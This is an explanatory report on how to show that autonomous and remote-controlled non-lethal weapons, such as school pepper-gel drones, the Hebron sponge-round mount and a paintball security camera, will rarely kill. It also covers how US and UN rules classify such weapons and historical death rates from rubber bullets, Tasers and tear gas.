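# Showing that autonomous systems meant to be non-lethal will almost never kill

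## What has to be shown, and for which systems

A non-lethal system is a weapon or security device intended to stop, repel or disable people without killing them, such as pepper spray, sponge-tipped rounds or a stun gun. These weapons do occasionally kill, so some organisations prefer the term "less-lethal". For most of their history, a person held the weapon and chose when to use it. Armies and companies have since put the same weapons on drones, ground robots and gun mounts, mostly under remote control, and at least one company has offered a device that can fire by itself. An autonomous system, once activated, selects and acts on a target without further human input. Anyone who claims that such a machine will almost never kill needs evidence, and the kind of evidence depends on the exact claim.

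For example, Mithril Defense, a company in Austin, Texas, offers drones to American schools under the name Campus Guardian Angel. Its first customer was Deltona High School in Florida, which has about 1,700 students. *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) described a plan for 39 drones there, docked in ballistic boxes in the hallways. A teacher who sees an attacker presses an alert button, pilots in Austin take control of the drones, and the company aims to confront the attacker within 15 seconds. According to *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), the drones can flash strobes, sound sirens, spray pepper gel or ram a person at 60 mph, and at least nine schools in Florida, Georgia and Colorado were to have them in 2026.

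Such a drone could kill someone by hitting them, as well as with its pepper gel. The Washington Times (2025) reported that each aircraft weighs 4 to 6 pounds, and CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* (2026) put the top speed in hallways at 50 mph, somewhat below the Inquirer's figure. At those weights and the two reported speeds, the impact energy would be roughly 450 to 980 joules, compared with about 115 for a baseball thrown at 90 mph. The severity of the injury would depend on where the drone hits and how much of its plastic frame crumples, but at a demonstration covered in The Texas Tribune's *Photos* (2026), a drone hit a punching dummy hard enough to knock it down.

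The system could also lead to the death of someone other than the attacker. Curtis Lavarello, a school security consultant, told The Philadelphia Inquirer he worried that a pilot might hit a fleeing student or mistake a police officer for the attacker. EFF, an American digital-rights group, warned that even without an error by the drone, the attacker could shoot at it, miss, and hit people running away behind it. Any such death would count as an unintended fatality, meaning a death that the system, its platform or the reaction it provokes causes when nobody intended a death. A claim about the pepper gel alone would not cover most of these deaths.

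### What the machine decides and what a person decides

The school drones are remote-controlled. A teacher raises the alarm, and a pilot finds the attacker through the drone's camera and chooses whether and how to use force. DroneXL's *Mithril Defense Puts Pepper-Gel Drones in High School Hallways* (2026) states explicitly that they are not autonomous weapons, and Roebuck's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (2026) still described remote pilots at Deltona in October 2026. Remote control has its own hazards. *Less-Lethal Payloads for Robotic and Automated Response Systems*, by Everett, Kogut and colleagues at a US Navy research centre, lists several for ground robots, including delays in the radio link, poor awareness of the surroundings and an excessive burden on the operator.

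Axon, the company that makes the Taser stun gun, proposed a similar division of labour in June 2022. Its announcement, carried by Police1, described a small drone armed with a Taser. Algorithms would help aim the weapon, and an authorised human operator would make every decision to use force. Nine of the twelve members of Axon's ethics board resigned over the plan. In a report written with the Policing Project, the former members disclosed that the safeguards they had worked out included a promise never to release a drone with an autonomous weapon. Axon paused the programme, and its chief executive, Rick Smith, called the drone "an idea, not a product", as Police Magazine reported. But the next year, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*, Smith announced partnerships with several drone companies.

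Software had a larger part in the gun mount that the Israeli army installed over a roadblock in Hebron, in the West Bank, in September 2022. According to AURDIP's *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*, a repost of a Haaretz report, the mount was built by Smart Shooter, whose systems use image processing to follow and lock on to targets. During the pilot stage it was to fire only sponge-tipped rounds. In the army's own account, IDF's *New Remote-Controlled System for Non-Lethal Means* (2022), a trained soldier controls the mount and marks a person as the target. The software then helps direct the round at that person, and towards "less sensitive areas" of the body. This is remote control with computer-assisted aiming, and a software error could still kill, for instance if the tracking slipped from the marked person's leg to a child's head.

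Public descriptions of the Hebron mount disagree about whether it is autonomous or remote-controlled. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Israel Deploys AI-Controlled Machine Gun at Hebron Checkpoint* (2022), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the mount as tracking and firing at targets autonomously. The army has an interest in calling it remote-controlled, but Haaretz also reported that it is, and the army's account is more detailed than the summary. A reader who relied on the summary would put the mount in the wrong class.

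The clearest autonomous example is PaintCam Eve, a home security camera that the Slovenian company OZ-IT announced in 2024. It fires paintballs or, as an option, tear gas pellets. In the promotional video, as described in Popular Science's *Startup pitches a paintball-armed, AI-powered home security camera*, the device warns a stranger, counts down five seconds and shoots him in the chest, with no human operator involved. The owner draws a warning zone and an action zone in advance and can switch between automatic and manual modes, according to Homecrux. In manual mode the owner decides whether to fire, so a setting in an app determines whether the same hardware is autonomous. OZ-IT published few specifications and no release date ahead of its crowdfunding campaign, so PaintCam is evidence of what a company was willing to offer, but not of how such a device performs in use.

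Some autonomous systems target only objects but can still harm people. The US Army has tested a self-driving pickup truck with a shotgun turret that shoots down drones at ranges of 10 to 100 metres, according to the technology news site Tom's Hardware. Shot that misses the drone can hit someone further away, a drone that is hit falls on whatever is below, and the truck can run someone over. Nearly all of the risk from such a system falls on bystanders, and its designers may never have considered harm to them as part of the weapon's effect.

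Most of the documented systems are not autonomous. They are still relevant because replacing the pilot or soldier with software would not change the drone's weight or the sponge round's force.

### Severity, probability, exposure and confidence

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) gives the American military a standard method for system safety. Engineers in this field describe a risk by its severity, or how bad the harm is, and its probability, or how likely the harm is to happen. Here the harm is death, so the severity is fixed. The quantity to estimate is the fatality probability, which is the chance of at least one unintended fatality per stated unit of use.

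Published figures for non-lethal weapons often measure something other than the risk of death. *Developing Non-Lethal Weapons* (Burgei, Foley and McKim, 2015) explains that the US military specifies a "risk of significant injury", for example a 5 percent probability at defined ranges. Significant injuries include deaths, permanent impairments and any injury that needs more than first aid in the field. A weapon that exactly met the 5 percent figure might kill nobody, or in principle as many as five in every hundred people it hit. The figure also excludes injuries from improper use, such as a shot at the wrong range or the wrong part of the body.

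The unit of use matters as much as the number. A deployment is one activation of the system in the field, whether or not it uses force, and an engagement is one use of force against a target. Exposure is the total amount of use over which a probability applies, such as all the deployments of a fleet in a year. Suppose that an army owns 1,000 computer-aimed gun mounts. It activates each one 50 times a year for 100 hours at a time. One deployment in ten leads to an engagement, and each engagement takes four shots. The maker states that the chance of a death is "one in a million". What that means for the fleet depends entirely on the missing unit:

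| One in a million per... | Units of use in a year | Average number of fatal units a year | Chance of at least one death in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot | 20,000 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Engagement | 5,000 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| Deployment | 50,000 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Hour of operation | 5,000,000 | 5 | 99% |
| Mount per year | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Whole fleet per year | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |

The same phrase can mean five fatal hours a year or one fatal year in a million. The third column is the exposure *n* multiplied by the probability *p*. The last column is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance of at least one death in *n* independent uses. When *np* is small, the two columns are almost equal.

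That formula holds only if the uses are independent, and uses of machines that share software are not. Such machines can fail together from a common cause, which is one fault or condition that defeats several safeguards, or many units, at once. If a faulty update reached all 1,000 mounts on the same night, the long-run average might be no higher than the table shows, but the deaths would come together, after years in which the fleet had looked safe. Human guards also make mistakes, but they rarely all make the same one at the same time.

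Some units also leave out certain deaths. A probability of death per shot excludes people killed when a drone hits them before it has sprayed anything, or when they fall in a panicked crowd. A probability per deployment includes these deaths, but it changes with the mix of deployments. For the school drones, it would depend on whether staff launched them only against gunmen or false alarms also sent them into corridors full of students. Their maker, Mithril, allows for a fairly wide range of uses. Its chief executive, Justin Marston, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the drones would not break up a schoolyard fight but could respond if one of the students pulled a knife.

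A fatality probability has to come with its operating conditions, meaning the places, people, weather, ranges and tasks for which someone claims the system is safe. Burgei and colleagues give the example of a launcher that can fire a 40-millimetre projectile beyond 100 metres, where it might cause unacceptable injuries. The conditions should also include crowding. Issa Amro, a Palestinian activist in Hebron, objected that the army had placed its weapon mount where hundreds of people pass, so "any failure of this technology could impact many people", as quoted in The New Arab's *Israel installs remote-controlled weapons system at Hebron checkpoint, alarming Palestinians*.

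Testers can only estimate a new system's true fatality probability. To guard against an estimate that is too low, they usually report an upper confidence bound. A 95% bound comes from a statistical procedure that would give a value above the true probability in 95% of repeated uses. This does not mean that a particular machine has a 95% chance of being safe. A complete claim might be "less than one in 100,000 per deployment, at 95% confidence, in school corridors, with a trained pilot". If any part is missing, two people can agree on the claim while meaning very different levels of danger.

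### No death intended, none seen, and a death shown to be very unlikely

People who call a system non-lethal may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that nobody intends a death. The choice of payload and the instructions to operators can establish this, and there is little reason to doubt it for the systems above. The army says, for example, that the Hebron mount does not include live fire. But a system designed not to kill can still kill someone, and the intention does not establish how likely that is. Burgei and colleagues, who worked for the US military's non-lethal weapons office, state that such weapons need not have a zero probability of harmful effects.

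A second claim is that no death has occurred so far. How much this shows depends on how much a system has been used in the field, and the newest systems have hardly been used at all. In October 2022 the army said that the Hebron mount was not yet in operational use. Axon had no finished drone when it paused its programme. Mithril's drones had never faced a real school shooting when Blad and the Inquirer wrote about them. The absence of recorded deaths is also informative only if somebody would have noticed a death, including one in hospital days later, and traced it back to the machine.

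Demonstrations provide less evidence of safety than one might expect from their number. The Texas Tribune counted 25 demonstrations of the school drones. Even 25 genuine deployments without a death would be weak evidence that the drones almost never kill, because a drone that killed someone in one deployment out of fifty would get through 25 without a death about 60% of the time. And the demonstrations were not genuine deployments. The one the Tribune attended took place during the winter break, with police officers and other officials in the building instead of students, and EFF noted that the demonstrations visible online involve crashing drones into stationary mannequins.

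The third claim, that a death is extremely unlikely, is the one that would justify "almost never". It requires an upper confidence bound on the rate of deaths, per stated unit and under stated operating conditions, that is below the level the people responsible have agreed to accept. Test results alone can rarely show this, so developers of dangerous machines write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A regulator can then use the safety case to decide the system's risk category, the class in a rule or policy that determines which limits, reviews or bans apply to it.

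The school pilots were not designed to produce such evidence. Florida plans to count violent incidents at the participating schools, measure response times and survey parents, students and staff on whether they feel safer, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. None of these measures estimates how often a drone would kill someone. The state approved another $564,000 for the following school year when the drones at Deltona had not yet been used.

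## How current rules classify non-lethal autonomous systems

The main rules that bear on non-lethal autonomous systems classify weapons by what their designers intended, what the weapons can do, or both, rather than by how often they kill in tests and in use. None of them sets a maximum fatality probability, so a system can fall inside or outside a regulated class without anyone having estimated how often it would kill.

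### US policy on non-lethal weapons

The US Department of Defense's current policy, Directive 3000.03E (*DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy*, 2013), defines non-lethal weapons as those "explicitly designed and primarily employed" to incapacitate people or equipment immediately, while minimising deaths, permanent injuries and unwanted damage. The directive adds that these weapons do not eliminate the risk of death and are not intended to.

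The directive gives no figure for an acceptable risk. A weapon that killed one in twenty of the people it hit could still meet the definition if its designers had tried to keep deaths low and troops used it mainly to incapacitate. But it might well fail the legal review and the study of effects on people that the directive also requires.

A low death rate does not make something a non-lethal weapon either. The directive excludes cyber operations and any other capability not explicitly designed to incapacitate with few deaths, even if it has that effect. A cyber operation that shut down a radar without hurting anyone would therefore not qualify. A sponge round would still count as a non-lethal weapon even if it had killed several people.

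The policy's 1996 predecessor, *Policy for Non-Lethal Weapons* (Swett, 1996), stated more bluntly that non-lethal weapons "shall not be required to have a zero probability" of causing deaths or permanent injuries. But it also said that, when properly used, they should cause significantly fewer deaths and permanent injuries than physically destroying the same target would. The 2013 directive dropped that comparison.

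The comparison was a weak standard in any case. If destroying a target would kill the people there nine times out of ten, a weapon that killed them one time in ten would be a great improvement but still far from "almost never" killing. The comparison also assumes that soldiers would otherwise have destroyed the target, which is seldom true at a roadblock or a demonstration. The phrase "properly employed" is also a problem for autonomous systems. The maker of a sponge round can call it misuse when a soldier fires from too close, but the same shot is a fault in the system when software chooses the range and the point of aim.

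Both versions also allow forces to use non-lethal weapons to make lethal ones more effective. If a rifleman shot a fighter whom a device had immobilised, the device could therefore keep its non-lethal label, and its makers could truthfully report that the device itself had killed nobody.

### US policy on autonomy in weapons

A separate policy, Directive 3000.09, governs autonomy in American weapons. The think tank CNAS (2023) published the current version with commentary. The directive covers both lethal and non-lethal force, and it defines autonomous weapons as those that can select and engage targets on their own. Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this definition includes weapons designed to be less lethal and weapons that target only objects. An autonomous gun mount that fired sponge rounds would count, even if its makers believed it could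 not kill.

A Pentagon directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts weapons whose force is both non-lethal and non-kinetic (working by something other than a physical blow, such as a radio signal) and whose targets are materiel, meaning equipment. A jammer that picked out hostile drones and cut their radio links would be exempt. A mount that fired sponge rounds would not be exempt, because the rounds are kinetic. A drone that sprayed pepper gel at people would also need approval, because the exemption never covers weapons that target people, however mild the payload.

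Even the exempt jammer could kill someone if a drone it disabled fell into a crowd. The exemption depends on the types of force and target, and it doesn't require anyone to show that such a death is unlikely.

A different exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, as long as they have no autonomous mode. If American forces bought a mount like the one in Hebron, where a soldier marks each person as a target, it would probably qualify. A military version of PaintCam, the paintball camera, would not qualify, because its owner can switch it from manual to automatic.

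Exempt systems still have to meet the directive's technical requirements. One, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2024), is that systems be "sufficiently robust to minimize the probability and consequences of failures". They must also break off an engagement, or obtain more input from the operator, if they cannot complete it as the commander and operator intended. These requirements are sensible, but "minimize" sets no numerical limit, so two developers could each do everything practicable and end up with failure rates that differ by a factor of a thousand.

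Neither directive appears to have changed in 2025 or 2026, although the evidence for 3000.03E runs only to late 2025. The latest amendment on the department's copy of 3000.03E in November 2025 dated from August 2018. Sari (2026), in a paper on how autonomous weapons select targets, still cited the 25 January 2023 version of 3000.09.

### What the United Nations characterization includes

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, where a Group of Governmental Experts has spent years discussing "lethal autonomous weapons systems". The word "lethal" has made the status of non-lethal systems uncertain, and successive drafts have dealt with it differently.

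At a session in September 2025, the chair's text defined "lethal" as the capacity to cause a person's death. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reports that this definition was removed later that week. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. Its main sentence did not mention death, and a sub-paragraph added that a system was not excluded just because someone could use it without loss of life, for example to damage objects or cause injury.

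The group agreed on a different wording in September 2026. Its final report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that "is capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without a human operator intervening. The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes and analyses the passage in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

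Under the chair's interpretation of the new wording, a maker's intention not to kill is no reason to exclude a system, although the wording at first appears to exclude non-lethal systems. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put his interpretation on the record before the group adopted the wording. According to an automatic, unofficial United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" govern everything after them, including the manner of engagement. He added that the characterization does not depend on the purpose for which a system was designed or on its primary function, and that the group had considered proposals to make it depend on these but had not adopted them. The American definition of a non-lethal weapon takes the opposite approach and starts from the maker's intention.

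Suppose that an army modified a mount like the one in Hebron so that software selected the targets, and then used it in an armed conflict. The two wordings would treat different versions of the mount as follows:

| Version of the mount | December 2025 draft | September 2026 characterization |
|---|---|---|
| Software selects people and fires sponge rounds at them | Included, since the main sentence did not require an ability to kill | Included if a sponge round's ability to kill counts as a capability |
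| The same mount, which can also fire live ammunition | Included | Included, even if soldiers never load live ammunition |
| Software selects and shoots down drones only | Included, since damaging only objects did not exclude a system | Included if the capability extends to bystanders killed by stray shot or debris |
| A soldier selects every target, and there is no automatic mode | Not included | Not included |

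The one weak point in the December column is that the sub-paragraph about non-fatal use referred to "a LAWS", meaning a system already in the class. A government could have argued that a weapon made only to fire sponge rounds was never "lethal". The main sentence gave that argument little support, but the draft didn't define "lethal".

Whether the September wording covers the sponge-round mount depends on how likely a death has to be before a system counts as capable of causing one. If any real possibility is enough, the wording covers nearly every weapon that strikes people. If the system must be able to kill reliably, the wording might not cover a mount that killed one in every hundred people it hit. The chair's statement favours the broader reading, but neither he nor the part of the text that Sari quotes gives a threshold.

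On the broader reading, a maker would gain little by showing that deaths are rare, because a mount that kills once in ten million engagements is still capable of killing. To remove the mount from the class, the maker would have to show that it cannot kill at all, which is much harder to show and probably false for anything that fires projectiles at people. A capability test protects against misleading labels, but it also puts a very safe system in the same class as a machine gun.

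The characterization could also cover non-lethal devices that work alongside lethal ones. The December draft required the components of a system to be "functionally integrated", whereas the September text requires only that they operate together. Sari argues in EJIL: Talk! that this could include sensors and other parts of a network merely because they could contribute to an attack. He does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but notes that states might then have to legally review equipment that is not itself a weapon. On his reading, a pepper-spray drone that could pass a person's position to an armed drone might count as part of a lethal system, regardless of its own payload.

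None of this is binding law. The chair called the passage a working characterization, and Turkey stated for the record that it considers the passage descriptive and open to later change. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought last-minute changes to the text, some of them fundamental.

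The treaty's Review Conference followed in November. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, the states agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord. They did not commit to binding rules, so the wording could change again before it binds anyone.

### Whether the capability test is too broad

The philosophers Lundgren and Wood object that the September characterization is far too broad. Many weapons engage only equipment but are still "capable of" engaging it in a way that results in loss of life. Their example is debris from a target falling on an inhabited area. An air-defence gun that shoots down drones would therefore count as a lethal autonomous weapon system, even if nobody has ever aimed it at a person. The objection matters because such weapons are common. The International Committee of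 the Red Cross reports in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent.

Lundgren and Wood seem to be right that "engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life" covers the deaths of bystanders. A government could reply that the phrase refers only to the death of the target, but the text contains no such limit, and a bystander killed by debris has died as a result of the engagement.

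Whether such breadth is a mistake depends on the rule's purpose. Falling debris kills people, so a duty to test a system and limit its effects makes sense for air-defence guns too. A ban on the whole class would be much harder to defend, because it would remove weapons that protect ships and bases from missiles. Lundgren and Wood would start with a basic definition of autonomous weapons that is neutral about use, covering lethal and less-lethal armaments and both human and material targets, and then add narrower definitions for particular kinds of system. The basic definition would include an autonomous mount that fires sponge rounds, whether or not the mount counted as "lethal".

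The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the characterization the foundation for all the provisions that follow and urged states not to reduce its scope. The paper dates from August and addressed an earlier draft, but its reasoning still applies. The draft's other provisions included human judgement and control, testing in realistic and variable environments, and adequate predictability and reliability in how a system identifies, selects and engages targets. None of these provisions applies to a system that falls outside the characterization. A narrow definition based on design would therefore exempt a supposedly non-lethal weapon from the tests that could show whether it kills.

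Within the broad class, the ICRC proposed restricting autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and prohibiting those triggered by people or aimed at them. That would partly answer the objection about debris, because an air-defence gun could stay in the class without being banned. The December draft had also restricted these systems to military objects, and the ICRC criticised the removal of that restriction.

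The ICRC's proposed prohibition has no exception for non-lethal payloads, so if the sponge-round mount counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system, the prohibition would ban it however rarely it killed. The ICRC's reasons apply only in part to non-lethal force. One reason is that in combat a machine might attack civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and firing a sponge round at a surrendering soldier is still an attack on him. Another reason is that such weapons could spread to policing, where human rights law permits force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. But where an autonomous mount firing sponge rounds would replace one firing live ammunition, a ban could lead to more deaths, and the working paper does not discuss that case.

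### Police, schools and private owners

The American directives bind only the military, and the UN talks concern weapons in armed conflict, so neither covers the school drones, PaintCam or any robot that a police department buys. Few other rules in the United States apply to them. Guariglia's *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (EFF, 2026) states that no laws protect Americans from police use of armed drones and robots.

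A few states limit weapons on drones, and they treat non-lethal weapons in different ways. North Dakota's 2015 drone law prohibits lethal weapons on police drones. The original bill also banned non-lethal weapons, but legislators narrowed it, and the final law leaves room for weapons such as pepper spray and stun guns. Whether a weapon is allowed therefore depends on whether it counts as lethal, but the law doesn't require anyone to measure how often it kills. A drone with a Taser could be lawful there even if nobody had studied what happens when a person falls after the shock.

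Minnesota's 2020 law is stricter and forbids police to equip drones with weapons of any kind. A bill introduced in Massachusetts in 2023 would have extended beyond police and drones to a general ban on arming robots, with some exceptions. It defined weapons to include stun guns and chemical irritants as well as firearms. Such rules avoid the dispute over what counts as lethal, but under them, proving that a payload is safe does not help its maker comply.

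Laws that apply only to police agencies may also not cover the school drones, because a private company's pilots fly them. It could then be illegal for a police officer to use a drone in a school corridor but legal for a contractor to use the same drone there.

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army's autonomous mount for firing sponge rounds would therefore be outside the Act, but the same mount could fall within it in ordinary police use.

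## How weapons meant not to kill cause deaths, and how often

Police and soldiers have used rubber bullets, stun guns and tear gas for decades, and many people have died as a result. Nearly all the records are of weapons that a person controlled. From these records, it is fairly clear how such weapons kill but hard to estimate how often, mainly because few authorities publish how many times their officers use the weapons.

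### Blows and projectiles

A small, fast projectile can kill by piercing the brain, heart, lungs or an artery. A larger, slower one can kill without breaking the skin, by fracturing the skull, rupturing an organ or causing internal bleeding. *Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings* (Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 26 medical studies of rubber bullets, plastic bullets, bean bag rounds and similar projectiles. Penetrating wounds caused 56% of the 53 deaths in the review, and blunt injuries caused 23%. Twenty-six people died from injuries to the head or neck, and 15 from injuries to the chest or abdomen. Only one died from a limb injury, after a severe knee wound let an air bubble travel to the lungs.

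Most guidelines therefore recommend aiming at the legs, although some recommend the torso, according to *Lethal in Disguise 2* (2022), a report by Physicians for Human Rights and an international network of civil liberties groups. A projectile is fastest as it leaves the barrel, so manufacturers also set a minimum range, typically 10 to 15 metres for sponge rounds. But a shot from further away is more likely to hit the head instead of the legs, or to hit a bystander. Eight of the articles that Haar and colleagues reviewed reported shots from closer than the recommended range or linked the range to the severity of the injury, and several described injured bystanders.

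There is no agreed level of impact energy below which a projectile is safe. Many guidelines go back to a 1977 US Army study that put the threshold for severe damage at 90 foot-pounds, or about 120 joules. At their reported speeds, the school drones described earlier would carry roughly four to eight times that energy. But the army's testers used rubber balls about an inch wide, while a drone's frame crumples and spreads the blow over a larger area, so the threshold may overstate the danger from drones. It can also make a projectile look too safe. *Lethal in Disguise 2* gives the example of a birdshot pellet, which carries only about 8 joules but can kill at close range because it is so small.

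Energy per unit of area is a better guide to penetration than energy alone. *Penetrating injury to the chest by an attenuated energy projectile* describes tests on human cadavers in which a rubber bullet broke through between the ribs at an average of 33 joules per square centimetre. The army's one-inch ball at 120 joules delivers about 24 joules per square centimetre, and the birdshot pellet delivers more than 110. The paper is a case report on a patient with a penetrating chest wound from an attenuated energy projectile, a plastic round whose hollow nose is supposed to collapse on impact so that the round stays out of the body.

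A projectile can also kill someone it barely wounds. Thomas Friel, 21, died in Derry in 1973, days after a rubber bullet hit him. The Irish News' *PSNI use of plastic bullets more than doubles in a year* reported that a coroner eventually ruled that the fatal injury came from his head hitting the ground.

### Electric shock

A Taser fires two darts on wires and passes a pulsed current between them, which makes the person's muscles contract uncontrollably. The most detailed medical review is the National Institute of Justice's *Study of Deaths Following Electro Muscular Disruption* (2011). Its panel of doctors and other specialists considered nearly 300 deaths in the United States. The organisers excluded from the panel anyone who had been a litigation consultant for or against the manufacturers.

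A Taser could kill by causing ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping and the person usually collapses within about a minute. Experiments on pigs suggest that a Taser very rarely causes this directly. But in some pigs, a current between darts on either side of the heart forced it to beat very fast, and some of those animals died. Studies of human volunteers have found no lasting disturbance of the heart, but the experimenters usually attached clips to the skin instead of firing darts into it, and clips typically deliver less energy. Neither kind of experiment reproduces what happens to a frightened, exhausted person with a dart near the heart.

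Records of deaths are also ambiguous. In one review that the panel cited, doctors had recorded the heart rhythm of 56 people who collapsed within 15 minutes of a shock. Only four were in ventricular fibrillation, and one of those four had collapsed within a minute. The panel concluded that fibrillation was unlikely to explain most deaths in custody. It said a shock could in theory start a fast heart rhythm that turned into fibrillation minutes later, but it knew of no documented human case. Most of the deaths involved repeated or prolonged shocks, and the panel advised officers to avoid continuous shocks of more than 15 seconds where possible.

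The panel was more certain about indirect causes. A person who loses control of their muscles cannot break their fall and can die of a head injury. Someone on a steep slope or a tall structure can fall further, and someone in water can drown. Sparks can ignite petrol or the flammable propellant in some pepper sprays, so two payloads that are each fairly safe could be deadly on the same robot. An autonomous system would have to recognise surroundings, such as a staircase, where an otherwise harmless shock can kill.

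### Chemical irritants and crowds

Tear gas and pepper spray inflame the eyes and airways. A healthy person in the open air can usually walk away and recover. In a closed room the concentration stays high, and the dose grows the longer someone stays. People with asthma or another lung disease are at greater risk because their airways may narrow so much that they can't breathe. *Lethal in Disguise 2* also lists wounds from the canisters, alongside injuries to the lungs, skin and eyes.

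The report documents more than 119,000 people injured by chemical irritants since 2015, according to Medical Xpress (2023), which described the count as partial. No one has a matching figure for how many people breathed the gas, so this count can't be turned into a risk per exposure.

Irritants can also kill by making a crowd run. In October 2022 Indonesian police fired tear gas inside the Kanjuruhan football stadium, and 135 people died, most of them in a crush at the exits. A study of the gas's toxicity would not have predicted those deaths. The fatality probability also wouldn't reflect the scale of the disaster, because it would count it as one fatal deployment, the same as a deployment that killed one person. A drone that sprayed an attacker in a school corridor, which also has few exits, could set off a similar rush on a smaller scale.

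### Deaths per casualty and deaths per round

Published death rates for impact projectiles vary widely, largely because researchers divide the deaths by different things. Haar and colleagues reviewed 26 studies, published between 1990 and mid-2017, and divided by the 1,984 people whom projectiles had injured or killed. Of these people, 53 died (2.7%, or one in 37) and another 300 were permanently disabled. The total excludes anyone whom a round missed and most people who had only a bruise. More than half of the recorded injuries came from rounds containing metal, which appear to be more lethal than plain rubber or plastic.

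*Lethal in Disguise 2* repeated the search for 2016 to 2021 and found 2,190 casualties, of whom 12 (one in 183) died. The lower rate doesn't show that the weapons became safer, because about three-quarters of the casualties came from Indian-controlled Kashmir, where police fired metal birdshot and doctors published many studies of eye injuries.

All 12 deaths involved metal projectiles. This is some evidence that sponge and plastic rounds are less deadly, but fewer than a fifth of the casualties came from single projectiles of any kind. Non-metallic rounds have killed people elsewhere, including two in Yunnan, China, whom police shot in the chest with rubber projectiles in 2008, according to *Verification and optimization of impact-response consistency in human thoracic targets*.

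Northern Ireland has better figures, because the British government counted rounds as well as deaths. Police and soldiers there fired 124,829 baton rounds (large rubber or plastic bullets) between 1970 and November 1998, according to a ministerial answer in *Plastic and Rubber Bullets*, in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. The government attributed 16 deaths to the rounds, but Melaugh's *List of People Killed by 'Rubber' and 'Plastic' Bullets* names 17 people. Using the longer list, one person died for about every 7,300 rounds fired. This death rate per round is about 200 times lower than the death rate per casualty that Haar and colleagues found.

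Part of that gap could reflect different ammunition, but the Northern Irish records can be used to calculate deaths per casualty and deaths per round for the same weapon over the same years. From 1981 to 1996, police and soldiers fired 52,144 plastic rounds, and the police recorded 11 deaths and 564 injuries over those years, according to an answer in Hansard (1997). (The answer gives a total of 667 injuries up to June 1997, but its yearly figures add up to 567, which fits better with the 594 that the government reported in 1998.) That is one death for every 52 recorded casualties and one for every 4,740 rounds. The first rate is about 90 times the second, although both count the same deaths from the same weapon.

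| Data | Deaths | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact projectiles, studies from 1990 to 2017 (Haar and colleagues) | 53 | 1,984 casualties | 1 in 37 |
| Impact projectiles, studies from 2016 to 2021 (*Lethal in Disguise 2*) | 12 | 2,190 casualties | 1 in 183 |
| Plastic rounds, Northern Ireland, 1981 to 1996 | 11 | 575 recorded casualties | 1 in 52 |
| Plastic rounds, Northern Ireland, 1981 to 1996 | 11 | 52,144 rounds fired | 1 in 4,740 |
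| All baton rounds, Northern Ireland, 1970 to 1998 | 17 | 124,829 rounds fired | 1 in 7,300 |

None of these sources gives the number of deaths per person hit, which is the figure a designer would most want. For the plastic rounds, it must lie between the two Northern Irish rates. It would be close to 1 in 4,740 if nearly every round hit someone, and close to 1 in 52 if the police recorded nearly everyone who was hit. Manufacturers and critics could correctly quote very different rates from the same data.

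Even the lower rate is high for a large fleet. The 1,000 gun mounts in the earlier example together fire 20,000 shots a year. At one death per 4,740 rounds, they would kill about four people a year, compared with one every 50 years if the risk were one in a million per shot. Modern sponge rounds may well be much safer than the plastic rounds of the 1980s, but neither review of the medical literature gives the number of sponge rounds fired, which is needed to work out how much safer they are.

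Deaths per round also depend on how often the rounds hit anyone. Rights & Security International's *2005 Report on Plastic Bullets* attributes three deaths to 55,834 rubber bullets, or one death per 18,600 rounds. The other 14 deaths on Melaugh's list came from 68,995 plastic rounds, or one per 4,900, even though doctors generally regard plastic rounds as more accurate and less damaging than rubber ones. This is probably partly because inaccurate rounds miss more people. A gun mount that aimed better than a soldier could similarly cause more deaths per shot, even if each hit were less likely to kill.

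The rate for plastic rounds also changed over time. Seven of the 14 deaths occurred in 1981, during heavy rioting over the republican hunger strikes. From 1990 to November 1998 the security forces fired 13,887 rounds and killed nobody. At the earlier rate, that many rounds would be expected to kill three or four people. The figures can't show whether the change was due to better training, different situations or luck.

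### Counting people shocked, and counting deaths alone

Police departments log each use of a Taser, so studies can start from every use instead of from hospital patients. *Safety and injury profile of conducted electrical weapons* (Bozeman, Hauda and colleagues, 2009) covers every use against a suspect by six American police agencies over three years. Doctors reviewed the police and medical records of all 1,201 people. Three had significant injuries: two had bleeding or other injuries inside the skull after falls, and one had severe muscle breakdown. Two people died in custody, but medical examiners did not find that the Taser had caused or contributed to either death.

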